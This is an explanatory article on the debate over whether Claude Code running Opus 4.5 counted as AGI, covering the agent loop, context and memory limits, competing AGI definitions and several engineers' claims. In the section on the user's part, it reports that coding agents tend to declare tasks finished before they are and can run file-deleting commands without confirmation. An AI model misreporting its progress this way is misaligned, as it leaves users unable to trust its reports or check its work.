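# Claims that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 amounts to AGI, and the replies

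## Claude Code, Opus 4.5 and the meanings of AGI

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets a language model open and change files on a user's computer, run commands and respond to the results. Anthropic released it for programmers in February 2025. In November the company released a new model to run inside it, Claude Opus 4.5. Over the next two months a number of people, including the engineer Jackson Kernion and the policy writer Dean Ball, said publicly that the combination was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Others replied that it was not AGI, or was AGI only in a weak sense. They disagreed partly about what the system could do, but arguably more about what the term requires, since researchers and companies had by then published several conflicting definitions.

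### How Claude Code works

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It can write a program but can't run it, so it gets no feedback when the program crashes. Claude Code lets the model run the program and see the result. Anthropic's user guide, *How Claude Code works*, calls this kind of software around a model an "agentic harness". The harness gives the model tools, which are small functions for opening files, editing them, searching the web and running commands in the terminal (the text window through which programmers control a computer).

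The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to use it on. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, this cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

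Anthropic's own example is the request "fix the failing tests", where a test is a short program that checks whether the main program gives the right result. Suppose a user types this in the folder of an online shop. The first tool call runs all the tests, and one fails because a discounted total is 100 instead of 90. The model then searches for files that mention discounts, opens two of them, and finds a function that applies the discount only before a date that has now passed. The next two calls edit the function and rerun the tests. The discount test passes, but a refund test now fails because refunds relied on the same function. That error message is also in the conversation, so the following calls open the refund file, change it and run the tests a third time. All the tests pass, and the model writes a short report of its changes.

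The model chooses each of these steps based on the result of the previous one, and a long task can take dozens. For bigger jobs, the user can first ask for a plan in Plan Mode, where the model explores the files without editing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* explains that the new model also asks clarifying questions in this mode and writes a plan that the user can correct before work begins.

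The loop makes a model look much more capable than its first attempts suggest, because it can try again after a wrong attempt. This depends on the computer having a way to check whether an attempt worked. Simon Willison (2026) gives an example in *november-2025-inflection*, a collection of posts from his blog on programming and language models. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had a coding agent (not Claude Code) try about 120 experiments on Liquid, a twenty-year-old piece of the company's software, and it ended up 53% faster on the benchmarks. Willison attributed much of this gain to the 974 tests that Liquid already had, but few jobs outside programming come with such extensive tests.

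The user can stop the model at any point by pressing Escape. The harness saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, so the user can undo edits, but not commands that affect other machines, such as putting a website live. In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before each edit and command. The default for most people has since become an automatic mode, in which a classifier, a second piece of AI software, checks most actions and blocks the risky ones. The amount of human supervision therefore depends partly on a setting, which complicates any definition of AGI that includes autonomy.

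### The context window, compaction and memory

Everything the model takes into account during a task has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with a window of 200,000 tokens, perhaps 150,000 English words. That is ample for a conversation, but an agent fills it much faster because the window also has to hold the harness's instructions, every file the agent opens and the output of every command it runs.

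When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code compacts the session by replacing the full history with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Someone who typed "never touch the payments folder" at the start of a long session can't count on the rule still being there after compaction. One way to delay compaction is to give parts of the job to subagents, which are further copies of the model that have their own context windows and return only a summary of what they did.

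Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window and retains nothing from earlier sessions unless it was written down. The standard remedy is CLAUDE.md, a text file in the project folder that holds instructions, conventions and background. The harness loads this file at the start of every session. Newer versions of Claude Code also save notes automatically, for instance on a user's preferences, and load the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them each time.

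None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model therefore lacks what researchers call continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training. A human programmer is better at a new job after three months than on the first day, and only a small part of that improvement could be written down in a file of notes.

Opinions differ on how far the notes make up for it. In *Claude Code Hits Different*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described adding a reminder to CLAUDE.md whenever the agent made a mistake or went against his taste. He felt that this was the beginning of models seeming to learn continually. He also passed on a remark by his fellow enthusiast Doug O'Laughlin that Claude with a hundred times the context window and speed would be AGI, which implies that Claude at the time was not.

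Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had been much more skeptical a few months earlier. They call the use of huge context windows in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Both views seem partly right, since a reminder file works well enough for rules that someone can state in a sentence, but the objection holds for know-how that nobody has put into words.

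### Opus 4.5 and the "November inflection"

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and called it the best model in the world for coding, agents and computer use. It scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of real bug reports from open-source projects. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini*, no model had passed 80% before; OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 77.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76.2%. A lead of three to five points is hardly large enough to make people start calling a model AGI.

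A second result got more attention. Anthropic gives applicants for its performance engineering jobs (the work of making software run faster) a difficult take-home exam with a two-hour limit, and it reported that Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any previous human candidate. Anthropic explained in a footnote that this score came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them. Without a time limit, and working inside Claude Code, the model equalled the best human candidate. Anthropic also pointed out that the exam does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years.

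Cost got less attention at the time, though it probably did as much to change people's habits. At a medium setting, Opus 4.5 matched the best SWE-bench score of Anthropic's previous coding model, Sonnet 4.5, with 76% fewer output tokens. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and removed the separate Opus caps for Claude Code users with access to the model, so people could now leave the strongest model running all day.

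The enthusiasm came later than the release. On 4 January 2026 Willison (2026) wrote that the new models felt like "an inflection point". A gradual improvement had tipped them over "an invisible capability line", and many harder coding problems had suddenly opened up. (He named GPT-5.2 alongside Opus 4.5. His later posts instead name GPT-5.1, the OpenAI model released in November.) In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, written on the anniversary of the release, Willison (2026) said that before Opus 4.5 he had not used Claude Code every day, because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. Opus 4.5, he wrote, was the first model whose default result was generally right.

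If this is right, it explains how a few points on a benchmark could feel like a leap. An agent that needs correcting half the time is tedious to supervise. Once failures are rare enough, the user stops watching each step and hands over whole tasks, so a small gain in accuracy makes the agent much more useful.

The model came out in November, and Willison attributes the delay until December to the holidays, which many people, himself included, spent tinkering with the new tools. By January they were ready to use them at work. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, gives the same explanation in *November Inflection* (2026), saying that people who were normally too busy with their jobs had a couple of weeks to try the models. Lambert was less sure. He also noticed that the jump in Claude Code seemed to arrive weeks after the model did, and he suspected that a small change to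 the product had unlocked large gains, "real (or perceived)". The two explanations are compatible, but the holiday one doesn't require a product change that nobody has identified.

Other programmers described the shift in stronger terms. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he noted "a number of asterisks". Max Woolf, until then a sceptic about coding agents, called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models only months older, and complained that he could not say so without sounding as if he were hyping them. These reports come from skilled people who chose their own tasks, so they are good evidence that the tools had become useful to such people but weaker evidence of how large the change was. The research organisation METR separately measures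 how long a task a model can complete. Lambert, though enthusiastic, found the models much easier to use on new projects than on large existing codebases.

He also noted that people were using Claude Code outside software, for email, calendars, notes and even decisions. This is possible because the agent is designed to do anything a person can do from the command line. With these uses, people went from discussing Claude Code as a good programming tool to discussing it as general intelligence.

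By late 2026, Opus 4.5 is an old model. Willison counts two further inflection points after it, the first being Anthropic's Claude Fable models in June and July.

### What would count as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since then. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, goes through nine of them.

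OpenAI's definition has the most commercial weight. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To meet this definition, a system has to work largely without supervision and do better than people, not just as well, at more than half of all paid work. OpenAI does not say how to count "most" or which humans to compare with. It is also unclear whether manual work is included; Morris and colleagues infer that it isn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. Even if manual work is excluded, programming is a small share of the total, and a coding agent would need comparable results in law, accounting, teaching, sales and much else. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) restated the company's aims in *Our principles*, with less emphasis on AGI according to heise online's *OpenAI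 redefines its mission* (2026). The claims about Claude Code came before that restatement, so the charter is the relevant text for judging them.

Looser definitions, at the other end, are based on what a system can do in practice and leave the standard low or unstated. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is the key property, and that the language models of that year already had enough of it because they could discuss almost any subject, handle many kinds of task in many languages, and pick up a new task from a few examples. On this view Opus 4.5 is AGI, but so was GPT-4, so the claim does not identify what changed in November 2025. Legg describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The roboticist Murray Shanahan wanted a system that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Mustafa Suleyman, another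 DeepMind co-founder, proposed the related idea of "artificial capable intelligence", which he would test by giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it makes $1 million within several months.

Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, says AGI must be about as resourceful and reliable as a human, and lists five tasks to test for it. One is to write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, which is the kind of work Claude Code is made for. Another is to cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

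Morris and colleagues try to accommodate most of these meanings by replacing the single threshold with a scale. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). They express performance as a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's written English, for example, only with that of people fluent in English.

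| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks | Earlier definitions that Morris and colleagues place here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg, Shanahan, Suleyman |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
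| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | |

"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI as of September 2023, and suggests that Competent AGI is the level most people had in mind. To reach that level, a system must do as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical work does not count, and the system only has to be able to do the tasks, not be deployed to do them. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent, so a system can be AGI at some level while a human still approves every step.

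The exam result for Opus 4.5 would be strong evidence of very high performance on one narrow task, but next to no evidence of generality. It is harder to say what would be evidence of generality, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up the test and what proportion a system has to pass. They think the proportion will be very high but probably not 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI by how well they can settle a dispute, credits the scheme with making generality explicit but criticizes it for lacking a fixed procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks. Still, one clear way to refute a claim of AGI is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

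Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to a test that someone could run. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10%, and AGI is a score of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which came out a few months before Opus 4.5, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, 4 for working memory, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it has recently learned.

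Hendrycks and colleagues did not score Opus 4.5, but under their scoring a system that stores nothing cannot get above 90%, however well it programs, and one that takes in no sound loses most of another 10 points. One may reasonably ask why hearing a rhythm should count toward general intelligence. They concede that equal weights are one choice among many, and that the total can mislead, since a system at 90% with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the full profile of scores. They also distinguish AGI from what they call Recursive AI, a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and by their definitions a system could be either one without being the other.

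Google DeepMind returned to the question after the claims about Claude Code. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten faculties, including social cognition and metacognition, and propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They set no official pass mark. They say that a system that falls behind people on even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence, and that one that beats the median on all ten matches at least half the sample.

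The older definitions don't address whether the candidate for AGI is the model, Opus 4.5, or the model together with its harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model gets credit for more intelligence in a better harness, as if a person became smarter when handed a calculator. They also want the human participants to have the same tools.

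The choice particularly affects the verdict on memory. Opus 4.5 alone retains nothing from one session to the next, but the system retains some information when it uses CLAUDE.md. Burnell and colleagues would have to count this, because they assess how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of the mechanism. The system might even earn a point or two on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, although they disapprove of workarounds, because one memory storage item tests whether it applies a user's rules and corrections consistently over time without a prompt. A file of coding conventions will not help with another item, which is recalling the plot of a film seen last week.

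## Jackson Kernion and Dean Ball say the system is AGI

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and worked on it at the White House for four months of 2025, made one of the earliest claims. Around mid-December he posted that he more or less believed Opus 4.5 in Claude Code met OpenAI's definition of AGI, and joked that saying so was unfashionable. A pseudonymous writer called Deepfates replied that the system was AGI. Ball agreed and called it "basically AGI".

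### The posts after Christmas

Most of the other posts date from 26 December to the first days of January. SmarterX (2026), a company with a podcast about AI in business, traced their order. On 26 December Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, wrote that Opus 4.5 was "pretty good". Andrej Karpathy replied that it was very good, and that anyone who had not kept up over the past 30 days had an outdated view of the subject. Neither man called Opus 4.5 AGI, but Jackson Kernion, who worked at Anthropic, did so the same day.

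Around then Karpathy also wrote a longer post saying he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Subagents, permissions, memory files and other features had arrived within about a year, and he thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine them properly. He compared them to a powerful alien tool handed around without a manual. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in an episode where he finds the evidence of accelerating AI less decisive than it looks, recalls that Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" two months earlier. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, Karpathy later said that the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, though he also listed errors they still made. His praise is stronger evidence because he had been sceptical, but he had changed his mind only about programming,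 and he had not achieved the tenfold gain he thought possible.

On 2 January Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, posted about a prototype that Claude Code had built in an hour. David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote the next day that he had done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Musk replied to Holz, "We have entered the singularity."

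The singularity usually means a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can foresee what comes next. This is a different and much larger claim than AGI. Musk gave no argument for it. Holz's holiday projects are hardly evidence, since they show one skilled person writing more software, and Holz said in the same post that he could sense the limitations. Musk owns a competitor to Anthropic, so he had no obvious reason to flatter its product, but he had a reason to encourage excitement about AI in general.

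In early January, the developer McKay Wrigley used a narrower phrase, calling Claude Code with Opus 4.5 "agi for devs". He wrote that many people had finally had a proper chance to play with the pair over the holidays. Taken literally, the phrase is close to a contradiction, because a system that is general only for one profession isn't general. Wrigley may have meant that developers could already use it for almost anything because they knew how to set it up and what to ask for, while other people could not yet. In *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5*, he argued that an agent's harness matters almost as much as its model. If the user's skill matters too, "agi for devs" is partly a claim about the developers, and the same difficulty comes up in Ball's argument.

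### Kernion's claim

Kernion had been at Anthropic for more than four years. He wrote that he had joined because he dreamed of building AGI, and that he now felt "Opus 4.5 is as much AGI as I ever hoped for."

Kernion is judging Opus 4.5 against his own past hopes, so nobody else can check whether it meets his standard. Someone who had hoped for a tireless programmer might be satisfied, while someone who had hoped for an artificial Einstein would not be, and neither would be wrong about the model. Kernion also doesn't say that Opus 4.5 is fully AGI, only that he had never hoped for more. Still, the system impressed a person who joined an AI company to build AGI and who probably didn't start with a low standard.

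Kernion's job at Anthropic gives reasons both to doubt his claim and to trust it. Anthropic's employees have an interest in their product's reputation, and most would be proud of it even without one. They also work at a software company, where much of the work is the kind Claude Code does best. On the other hand, they have used successive versions of these models heavily and can compare them. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, adds that the laboratories have more powerful models than the public does. If Kernion had used any of these, Opus 4.5 should have been less likely to excite him. His verdict probably deserves less weight, but his description of the system is worth considering because any customer can test it.

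He gave that description the next day, after reactions that SmarterX calls "swift and polarizing". Kernion answered that the sceptics had not experienced Claude Code. He wrote that anyone who used it would see it write arbitrary software, run into errors and reliably fix them, make helpful suggestions, and "perfectly follow any given instructions".

This is a fair answer to people who had only used chatbots, since a chatbot can't run a program and see it fail. It doesn't answer people like Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, who used Claude Code every day and was enthusiastic about it but still didn't think it was AGI.

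The description is also too strong in places. A single ignored instruction is enough to refute "perfectly", and compaction alone can cause one in a long session. "Reliably" is harder to refute because it depends on the tasks. Everything on Kernion's list is something a good programmer does, so even if the whole list were true, he would need a further argument, which Ball provides, to get from software to general intelligence.

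### Ball's argument

Ball made his case in posts and then in a January essay, Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, which he wrote for people who had never used a coding agent. He doesn't lay it out as a formal argument, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can control most of what a computer does by typing commands and writing programs.
2. Commands and programs are text, and language models have become very good at both.
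3. So anyone can now have custom software made by asking for it, with fairly high reliability and reasonable quality.
4. So the system can do nearly anything that a person can do at a computer.
5. People do a large part of today's valuable work at computers, so a system like this is AGI, or basically AGI.

Ball illustrates the first two points with the task of changing every "AGI" in a file to "transformative AI". With a mouse, the user has to find the file, open it in an editor and use find-and-replace. At the command line, one short but cryptic line of text does the same. Someone with a coding agent doesn't need to know that line and can just ask for the change in English. Ball calls this trivially easy for the agent, yet beyond what the vast majority of people can do with a computer. The agent can also download files, rent and manage cloud computers, and call on other AI models.

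In another example, from December, Karpathy asked Claude Code to get into his home automation system. It found the controllers on his wifi network, worked out which devices they were, looked up the manual online and told him which button to press to pair them. Karpathy had to press the button himself because pairing requires someone to hold it down physically. Claude Code then connected and turned his kitchen lights on and off, though nobody had written a program for this in advance.

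Ball says that agents can use the command line to operate a lot of a computer's functions but "importantly not all" of them, since many programs are designed for a person to look at a screen and click. He got tired of Claude taking over his own screen to test software, so he told it to set up a virtual machine, a simulated second computer, and do its clicking there. From then on, Claude started up the virtual machine whenever it needed to try out a feature by hand. Ball said that this alone made him feel that AGI had arrived. This is a good point in his favour, because a system that can build itself a missing tool has fewer fixed limits than its list of tools suggests.

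RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* attributes the excitement on X to people seeing the update to Claude Code as the automation of coding and "potentially of any work performed with a computer". The word "potentially" matters a great deal, because the weak point is the step from making software to doing the work. A program can do a job that consists of sending invoices, but if the job is deciding which late-paying customers to forgive, someone must first settle what to take into account, and that is most of the job.

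Deepfates drew the conclusion most directly, writing that "AGI is when a computer can use the computer". In the same post, Deepfates asked readers how much of their job is just getting the computer to do things, and told them that whatever is left over is their job now. But this implies that some work is left over, and whether the system meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much. Deepfates admitted that the answer varies a lot with the meaning of "humans" and "economically valuable work".

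Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the claim about OpenAI's definition. He said that humans still earn most wages, that labour productivity had not risen by more than 50%, and that he would not expect such a rise even if the system spread further. Ball objected that definitions of this kind assume their conclusion, because they count an AI as advanced only once people have lost their place in the economy. Greenblatt answered that he was using wages as evidence, not as part of the definition. Ball replied that the models had been this good for "like a picosecond of human history". He said that the raw capability was there and that, even if AI progress stopped now, all that remained was to spread it and build products on it.

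Ball is right that wages in December 2025 prove little, since no technology changes the economy in a month. But he doesn't answer Greenblatt's other point, that the big productivity gain would not come even after the system was widely adopted. Their main disagreement is about how productive the economy would be if everyone adopted Opus 4.5 and no better model ever came out. Economic statistics can't settle that, because better models came out within months.

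Ball's wording became more careful. In December he said that the system met OpenAI's definition of AGI. In the January essay he wrote that coding agents met "some definitions", without saying which, and called them "infant AGI". He also wrote that he would no longer be surprised to see AI in the national economic statistics by the end of 2026, which is a mild forecast for a system that outperforms humans at most paid work. In February he returned to *AI Summer*, the podcast he hosts with the journalist Timothy Lee. According to the description of his first episode back, *Dean is back!* (2026), he argued that agents like Claude Code are "something close to digital AGI". That claim is much easier to defend, because "digital" excludes human abilities that don't involve a computer.

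### What Ball built

The essay opens with Ball's main evidence, a list of things he had made in the past month. He used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and "most especially" Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but he does not say which system built what. The list therefore supports a claim about that winter's coding agents better than a claim about Opus 4.5 alone, and Ball does write about the agents in general.

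The projects vary a good deal in how easily someone other than Ball could check them.

| Project | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| A model that predicts US corn yields from climate, soil and satellite data | Compare its forecasts with the harvest |
| A system that gathers and analyses state bills on AI | Compare its output with the public text of the bills |
| Replications of three machine-learning papers | Compare the results with the published ones, given Ball's code |
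| Hundreds of experiments on language models that work on raw bytes | Rerun them, given the code |
| A chain of data collection and analysis on manufacturing and industrial policy | Recheck the figures, given the files |
| An agent for prediction markets and another that trades options | Read the account statements, over enough trades to rule out luck |
| Simulations of water systems, and dozens of educational games and simulations | Ask a specialist in each subject to examine them |
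| A personal blog with its own publishing system | Visit the site, though only Ball sees the system behind it |
| Automatic creation, sending and tracking of invoices | Ask Ball's clients |
| An agent that watches a particular art market | Only Ball knows what he wants it to find |
| Projects he could not discuss publicly | No way to check |

The corn model sounds the most impressive. Ball says it appears to be very accurate, but that the proof will come later. He is right to wait, because a model can match past harvests closely and still predict the next one badly. This can happen, for example, if some of its test data slipped into its training data. An agent can easily make that mistake, and an amateur would have trouble noticing it.

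The water simulations are weaker evidence. Ball calls them scientifically realistic, but he built them to learn the subject, so he was not yet in a good position to judge. A simulation with the wrong physics can run smoothly and look convincing. The invoices are better evidence than they sound, because a client can spot a wrong bill without special expertise and will complain.

A reader of Hyperdimensional asked Ball for links to the code or the resulting artifacts, which most of the checks in the table would require. The list also contains only successes. To judge how reliable the agents were, one would need to know how many projects Ball abandoned and how much correcting the others took.

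Even so, the list is remarkable for one person in one month, and Ball, unlike Kernion, did not work for Anthropic. It is good evidence that a capable user could get useful software on a wide range of subjects. But nearly all the projects end in a program, a dataset or a forecast, and none requires the agent to negotiate, manage people or keep a client happy for a year.

### The user's part in the work

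Ball says the user contributes a lot. He compares coding agents to a piano, which anyone can get a pleasant note out of but few people master. He writes that you can type anything into the box, and that the hard part is figuring out what to type. In a December post, he described the mentality needed to use the tool well as entirely alien to most people, who would have to learn to think a little like a software engineer. Ball calls himself a "humanities person", but he learned to code at a young age.

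This casts some doubt on the claim that "anyone" can now have software made, though there is some evidence for it. *Claude Coworks*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes Nikhil Krishnan, who describes himself as non-technical. In about an hour with Claude Code, Krishnan set up a daily email listing the three messages he most needed to answer. But he already knew what he wanted and could see at once whether it worked, neither of which is true of projects like the corn model.

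The same issue quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper on this point. Someone told her in college that the hard part of programming was knowing in enough detail what you want the computer to do, but she had found that the hard part was missing packages and baffling error messages. Claude Code took care of those, which left her with the problem of knowing what she wanted in enough detail. She said it felt like magic 99% of the time. The other 1% was maddening and took up far more than 1% of her hours, because she moved on as soon as something worked and spent her time on the failures, such as audio files that Claude had shuffled again.

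The user also has to judge the results. Ball warns that agents tend to say they have finished before they have, so he first makes them write a plan that lists the features and a way to verify each one. Agents are also careless with APIs, the channels through which one program uses another. They don't allow for APIs working badly, and they overlook services' limits on the number of requests, so they get blocked unless the user tells them to read the documentation carefully. Ball also points out that a command of a few characters can delete all of a user's files without asking for confirmation. He suggests that users who are unsure why an agent is requesting permission ask the agent. That will often help, but it relies on the judgment of the agent the user is trying to check.

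Needing instructions surely doesn't disqualify the system as AGI, since human employees have general intelligence and also need to be told what the company wants. The need for someone to check the work is more damaging to the claim. An experienced engineer who receives a vague request will ask what it is for, and will usually know when the result isn't good enough. If the agent depends on the user for that, some of the ability behind the finished product belongs to the user. One could measure how much by giving the same agent and goals to people who know less than Ball and seeing how much worse their results are.

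Mowshowitz credits Ball with observing that coding agents help most when the software isn't for other people and only has to satisfy its owner. Mowshowitz presumes that the code Claude wrote for him would horrify professionals, but he doesn't mind because it works. Professional programmers mostly get paid for software that strangers have to rely on, so an agent could be excellent at writing personal software and still fall short of them at their jobs.

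Ball's employment forecast also suggests that the system doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. He expects that humans will still have to define what "good" looks like and convince others of it. He thinks jobs that already involve this, "of which there are many", will be well defended, while jobs that consist only of producing discrete, well-defined outputs will be vulnerable. If there are many jobs the system can't take over, it is hard to see how it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Those jobs could still be a minority, though Ball doesn't say so. OpenAI's definition also requires a system to be "highly autonomous", and an agent that declares victory too early doesn't meet that requirement.

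### Whether competence at a computer is enough

If Ball is right that the system can do nearly anything a person can do at a computer, it would meet some existing definitions of AGI. It would certainly meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's loose definition, though GPT-4 did too. Suleyman's $1 million test could in principle take place entirely online. The closest thing to an attempt at it on Ball's list is his options trader, but he reports no returns.

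Among the stricter definitions, the level that Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI is the most favourable to Ball's claim, since it requires neither physical work nor autonomy. But it does cover learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, both of which a person does at a computer. If "nearly anything" includes these, Ball's claim comes close to Competent AGI, but his projects don't prove the claim because they test neither.

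By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system that is competent at a computer would not be AGI without long-term memory. Competence at a computer would not meet OpenAI's definition either, because that definition is about whole jobs, and in many jobs people reach decisions by talking to each other and use the computer to record them.

The supposition itself was also too generous in late 2025. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, listed the scores from the model's launch. Opus 4.5 got 66.3% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, up from 44.4% for Opus 4.1 and 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5, but it still failed about a third of the tasks. It scored 62.3% on MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can work with many tools. These figures may understate what Opus 4.5 could do inside Claude Code, because a coding agent can sometimes write a program instead of using the screen. Even so, a model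 with these scores is a long way from being able to do "nearly anything", let alone reliably.

Some people who like Ball's line of thought stop a little short of his conclusion. Philosophy of Computing's *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* calls coding agents a much more compelling case for AGI than language models by themselves, but is not sure that they amount to AGI, because they too have limitations. The philosopher writing there had long expected agents that could do a significant fraction of what people do with computers, and now considers this feasible.

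Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor who writes about using AI, later adopted a definition that fits Ball's argument almost exactly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he counts a system as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. In November 2026 he applied the definition to Claude Fable 5.2, a far stronger model than Opus 4.5, and decided that it was "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Ball might reply that it is fairer to compare AI with ordinary computer users than with experts. By that lower standard, his claim about Opus 4.5 is at least arguable, but it is no longer a claim about outperforming humans at most economically valuable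 work.

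## A one-hour prototype at Google and a fifteen-year-old bug

Ball's long list gives little detail about any one project, but two other engineers each described a single job in enough detail to separate the agent's part from their own. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on the programming interface to its Gemini models, posted in early January 2026 that Claude Code had produced in an hour what her team had built over the previous year. Her posts were about coding agents rather than AGI, but they reached millions of people during the argument over AGI and became part of it. Two weeks after she posted, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, used Claude Code to fix the library's oldest open bug. He later called this the arrival of AGI.

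### What Dogan's team was building

Dogan's first post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, begins "I'm not joking and this isn't funny." Dogan writes that Google had been trying to build distributed agent orchestrators since the previous year.

An agent orchestrator is software that coordinates several AI agents working on one job. It passes messages between them, divides computing resources among them and combines their results. "Distributed" means the work runs on many machines. Suppose a company wants agents to update 500 programs. The orchestrator has to divide the programs among the agents, keep track of which ones are finished, detect when a machine crashes halfway through, and stop two agents from editing the same file at once.

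An experienced engineer can write code for each of these. Choosing between designs is harder because they all have drawbacks. A central coordinator is easy to understand, but the whole job stops if it fails. Agents can instead take tasks from a shared queue, but this makes overall progress harder to track. After a crash, the system can restart a task, which wastes work, or resume from saved progress, which requires saving continually. Dogan doesn't say which choices divided Google, only that there were "various options" and that "not everyone is aligned".

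According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), Google lets its staff use Claude Code only on open-source projects. To test the tool, she therefore wrote a three-paragraph description with no confidential details and asked for a toy version based on existing ideas. An hour later she had a working prototype, though her first post already said that it wasn't perfect and that she was still improving it. She doesn't name the model, but it was most likely Opus 4.5.

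On 4 January, after the post had spread, Dogan added that Google had built several versions of the system over the past year, each with its own tradeoffs, and that there was no clear winner. She wrote that her prototype "isn't production grade and is a toy version, but a useful starting point". So when she wrote earlier that Claude Code "generated what we built last year", she can't have meant a finished system that Google could run. PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026) lists some of the work needed to get from a prototype to a finished system, including security, monitoring and connecting it to existing systems. Dogan also pointed out how hard it is to build infrastructure that suits many uses at a large company.

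### The hour and the year

Google's engineers spent the year building several versions, comparing them and failing to agree on one. Claude Code wrote one version, which nobody else had to agree to. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, saw this as an advantage, because AI "cuts through bureaucracy" and will produce a first version while a big organisation hesitates. That would help a team that had no version yet, but Google already had several, and it isn't obvious that another would have ended the disagreement.

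Comparing an hour with a year therefore greatly exaggerates the speedup. A fairer comparison is with the time Dogan would have needed to write the same toy version by hand, knowing what she knew by January. Nobody measured this, but if it would have taken her one or two working weeks, Claude Code was still 40 to 80 times faster at writing the code.

Dogan's statements don't quite agree, so it is harder to say how much of the design came from her. In the 4 January thread she wrote that coding agents can make a decent toy version in about an hour when someone prompts them with "the best ideas that survived". This sounds as if her three paragraphs contained the design. But in a reply that PPC Land quoted, she said she knew the ideal pattern by then and that Claude Code "was able to come up with it without instructions".

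Both statements could be true. Someone who has worked on a problem for a year will mention the requirements that turned out to matter, and that can point towards a design without naming it. The pattern may also be common in public code, in which case the model could have chosen it without weighing the alternatives as Google did. A simple test would be to have an engineer who had never worked on the problem write the three paragraphs, then run Claude Code on them ten times and count how often it chose the same pattern.

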